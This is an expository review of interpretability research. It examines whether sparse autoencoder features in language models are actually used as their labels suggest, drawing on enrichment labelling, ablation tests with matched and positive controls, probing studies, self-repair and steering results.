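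## Does the model use a feature in the way its label says?

Models sometimes use a feature in the way its label says. In one study of small language models, removing a feature had the effect its label predicted for 45% of strongly labelled features, but for almost none of the comparison features. This test is not conclusive for a single feature, because a feature with a correct label can fail it, and a feature can also pass because removing it disturbs the model more generally.

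### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. Two studies showed that decodable information isn't always used. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task, but probes could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, largely because the models had started with word vectors that contained this information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions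 lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't reduce word-prediction accuracy. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. Belinkov contrasts such findings with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of singular and plural verbs, so some probes do find information that a model uses.

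### Enrichment

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines the same question for SAE features. The researchers trained four SAEs, two for Pythia-160M (layers 4 and 8) and two for Pythia-410M (layers 8 and 16). Each SAE has 6,144 or 8,192 features, of which 32 fire on each token. They divided 1,200 Wikipedia passages into three parts with no articles in common, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to label the features and 20% to test the labels.

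Each label is a single token, the one whose frequency rises most after the feature fires. The size of this rise is called enrichment. For a feature $f$ and a next token $t$, it is

$$E=\frac{P(t\mid f\text{ fires})}{P(t)}=\frac{P(f\text{ fires}\mid t)}{P(f\text{ fires})}$$

If "send" makes up 0.1% of all next tokens but 5% of the tokens that follow the feature, its enrichment is 50. The researchers accepted a label if its enrichment was above 4.

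The second form of the equation shows that enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the feature's firing rate. This limit helps explain two problems the researchers encountered. They first ranked features by how often they fire, which selected features that are almost always on. All of these had the label "the" because that word is so common.

They then ranked features by enrichment, which favoured rare tokens. Suppose a feature fires 100 times in 30,000 tokens. If it fires before every occurrence of some token, its enrichment for that token is 300, whether the token occurs 3 or 29 times. The labels of the top twelve features occurred only 3 to 29 times, too few for a useful test, so the researchers required at least 60 occurrences.

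To check whether enrichment accepts meaningless features, they scored four null features for each SAE:

- a random direction
- the direction of the most enriched feature, with its numbers shuffled
- the same direction with random noise added
- the feature that fired least often without being completely silent

The test rejected all 16 nulls, which had enrichments of at most 1.2, but they were easy to reject. Even the noisy copies, which were meant to resemble real features, had enrichments of only 1.0–1.2, compared with 137–187 for the originals. The researchers counted the first three kinds as firing whenever the activation pointed even slightly in their direction. A direction that fires on half of all tokens can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it represents, while an SAE feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens can reach 200. Rejecting such nulls may show little more than that SAE features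 fire rarely. Random features that fire as rarely as real ones would be a harder test.

### Removing a feature

Between 605 and 1,453 features per SAE passed the enrichment threshold, and the researchers tested the 150 most enriched in each. They ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation while the model ran, then measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

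If a feature with the label "send" helps the model predict that word, removing it should do more damage where "send" comes next than elsewhere. The test statistic is

$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the average increase in loss where the labelled token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the average increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passes if $S_f$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive.

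Suppose removing a feature raises the loss by 0.30 before "send" and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. Then $S_f$ is 2.5 and the feature passes. If the loss rises by 0.20 elsewhere, $S_f$ is 1.0 and the feature fails, because the effect isn't specific enough to "send".

The researchers matched each feature with three control features from the same SAE that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. They tested these controls on the original feature's label. They also built positive controls, which are directions that should pass the test, by calculating which change in the activation would most increase the model's score for the labelled token.

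| Model and layer | Features tested | Enriched features that passed | Matched controls that passed | Positive controls that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | |

The difference of 0.45 between enriched features and controls has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.58. The control pass rate of 0.005 is slightly low because a set of three controls counted as passing only if most of them did. Counting only the first control in each set gives a rate of 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance.

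The 405 features exclude 191 whose labels were too rare in the test passages and 4 without a suitable control. Of those 191, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test passages. Counting all 191 as failures would lower the pass rate to 0.31.

The positive controls worked well in Pythia-160M, where 90% passed, compared with 40% of the enriched features. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing a positive control usually did less damage to the labelled token than to others. The enriched features passed six times as often as the positive controls in that layer, so the problem may be the directions constructed as controls, not the test. Either way, these controls can't be used to estimate how many real effects the test misses there.

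### The earlier run

Before a first run, the researchers committed to a main measure and to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval included zero. In that run, 46% of the enriched features passed, compared with 7% of the controls. Each feature had only one control, matched on how often it fired but not on how strongly.

Better matching may explain why the control rate fell from 0.07 to 0.005 in the final version, but other changes could have contributed. After seeing the first result, the researchers also separated the passages used for labelling from those used for testing, changed the standard error, and removed only the feature's own contribution instead of everything along its direction. They also changed what the label described, from the token on which the feature fired to the token that followed, so the similar pass rates of 0.46 and 0.45 measure different things.

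### When removal has an effect

Removing a feature may disturb the model without removing anything specific to the label. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of Elazar and colleagues' experiment and found this problem in two of three cases. To remove grammatical relations such as subject and object, the original method applied 779 projections to activations with 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%. A more precise method needed only 41 projections and reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random projections. BERT therefore appears to use this information, though much less than one would infer from the drop to 8.7%.

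The matched controls in the SAE study don't fully solve this problem because, although they fire about as often as the enriched features, they mostly fire in other places. Suppose a feature fires before half of the occurrences of "send" and on 0.1% of other positions, and that removing any component of its size raises the loss by 0.2 wherever it fires. Then $\Delta L_C$ is 0.1 and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is 0.0002. With a standard error of 0.04, $S_f$ is about 2.5, so the feature passes even though removing it does the same damage wherever it fires. A control that fires elsewhere would fail. A better control would be to subtract an equally large random vector at the same positions as the feature.

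Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, come closer to answering this question. They chose features whose directions promote a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They compared each with a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but promoted no such group. Across 16 sets of tests, removing the chosen feature changed the model's score for its top token more than removing the matched feature did in 88–100% of pairs.

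This is good evidence of a specific effect, but the high rate is partly a result of how the test works. If a direction promotes "freezer", subtracting it from a late layer's activations will usually lower the score for "freezer" almost by arithmetic. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met the selection criteria, and the result is little evidence about the others.

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, often produce activations outside the model's normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that are otherwise inactive.

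Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models and tested interventions meant to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she". When they optimised interventions on the altered models, 81–100% of the successes on this task depended mainly on planted pathways, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. To look for natural cases, they forced later neurons back into their usual ranges and checked whether the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron values. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the interventions from using the directions that normally carry the answer. The check can miss unusual combinations of normal values, so the true rates may be higher. Removing one SAE feature is usually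 a smaller change than these interventions, so the problem is probably less common there.

### When removal has no effect

More than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test, possibly because other features carry the same information. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features tied to a single word. In 178 of 208 tested layers, removing these features lowered the model's score for that word more than removing comparison features did. But for 96–98% of the features in two Llama-based models, the activation still ranked the word about as high after the removal as before. In most of the Gemma SAEs, this was true of only 62–71%.

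Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained, but their main comparison also changes the language model. Their comparison of two SAE families on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, is better evidence. The word kept its rank for 91% of features in one family and 68% in the other. Whether a feature seems necessary can therefore depend on how an SAE divides up the same activations. A stable rank is also weak evidence of redundancy, since a feature that contributes little would leave the rank unchanged too.

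Later parts of the model can also offset the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this after removing individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components don't react to the damage. They already oppose the removed component in normal operation, and their opposition fades when its signal disappears. In a task where models judge statements true or false, a later component's contribution to the correct answer follows

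$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's true/false signal, where 1 is normal operation, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative $\gamma$ means the later component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components tied to words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold more widely.

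Suppose an earlier component adds 5 points to the correct answer, and a later one has an "own" of 0 and a $\gamma$ of −2. Together they normally add 3 points. Removing the earlier component also removes the later one's −2, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. This is the correct net effect, but it understates the earlier component's direct contribution.

A label can also be right about when a feature fires but lead us to expect the wrong effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect patterns in the input from features that promote particular words in the output. Features in Gemma 2 rarely did both well, and detectors were mostly in early layers and promoters in late ones. One early feature fired on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". This feature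 would fail a test of whether it helps the model predict "primary", even though its label describes its input correctly.

The result also depends on the test. In the Pythia study, the researchers also added each feature where it was inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the labelled token. It did for 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test, while 30% failed both tests. But the addition test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may not be specific to the label.

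A failed test therefore has several possible explanations. Removing similar features together would help detect redundancy, and positive controls show whether the test can find effects of a known size. If the feature also doesn't fire on new texts that fit its label, the label is probably wrong.

### When use matters

To explain or change a model's behaviour using a feature, we need evidence that the model uses that feature. If a company suppresses a feature to prevent insults, the model's insults must depend on that feature. Steering experiments, such as those on reasoning features, also need to compare the resulting change in behaviour with the effect of equally large random changes to the model's activations.

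Arad and colleagues show that selecting features by their effects can improve steering. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards chosen concepts and kept only features that strongly promoted the expected words, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.

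Researchers don't need evidence that the model uses a feature in the way its label says if they only want to describe texts. A researcher can count customer complaints with a feature that reliably marks them, even if the reader model would predict the next word equally well without the feature.
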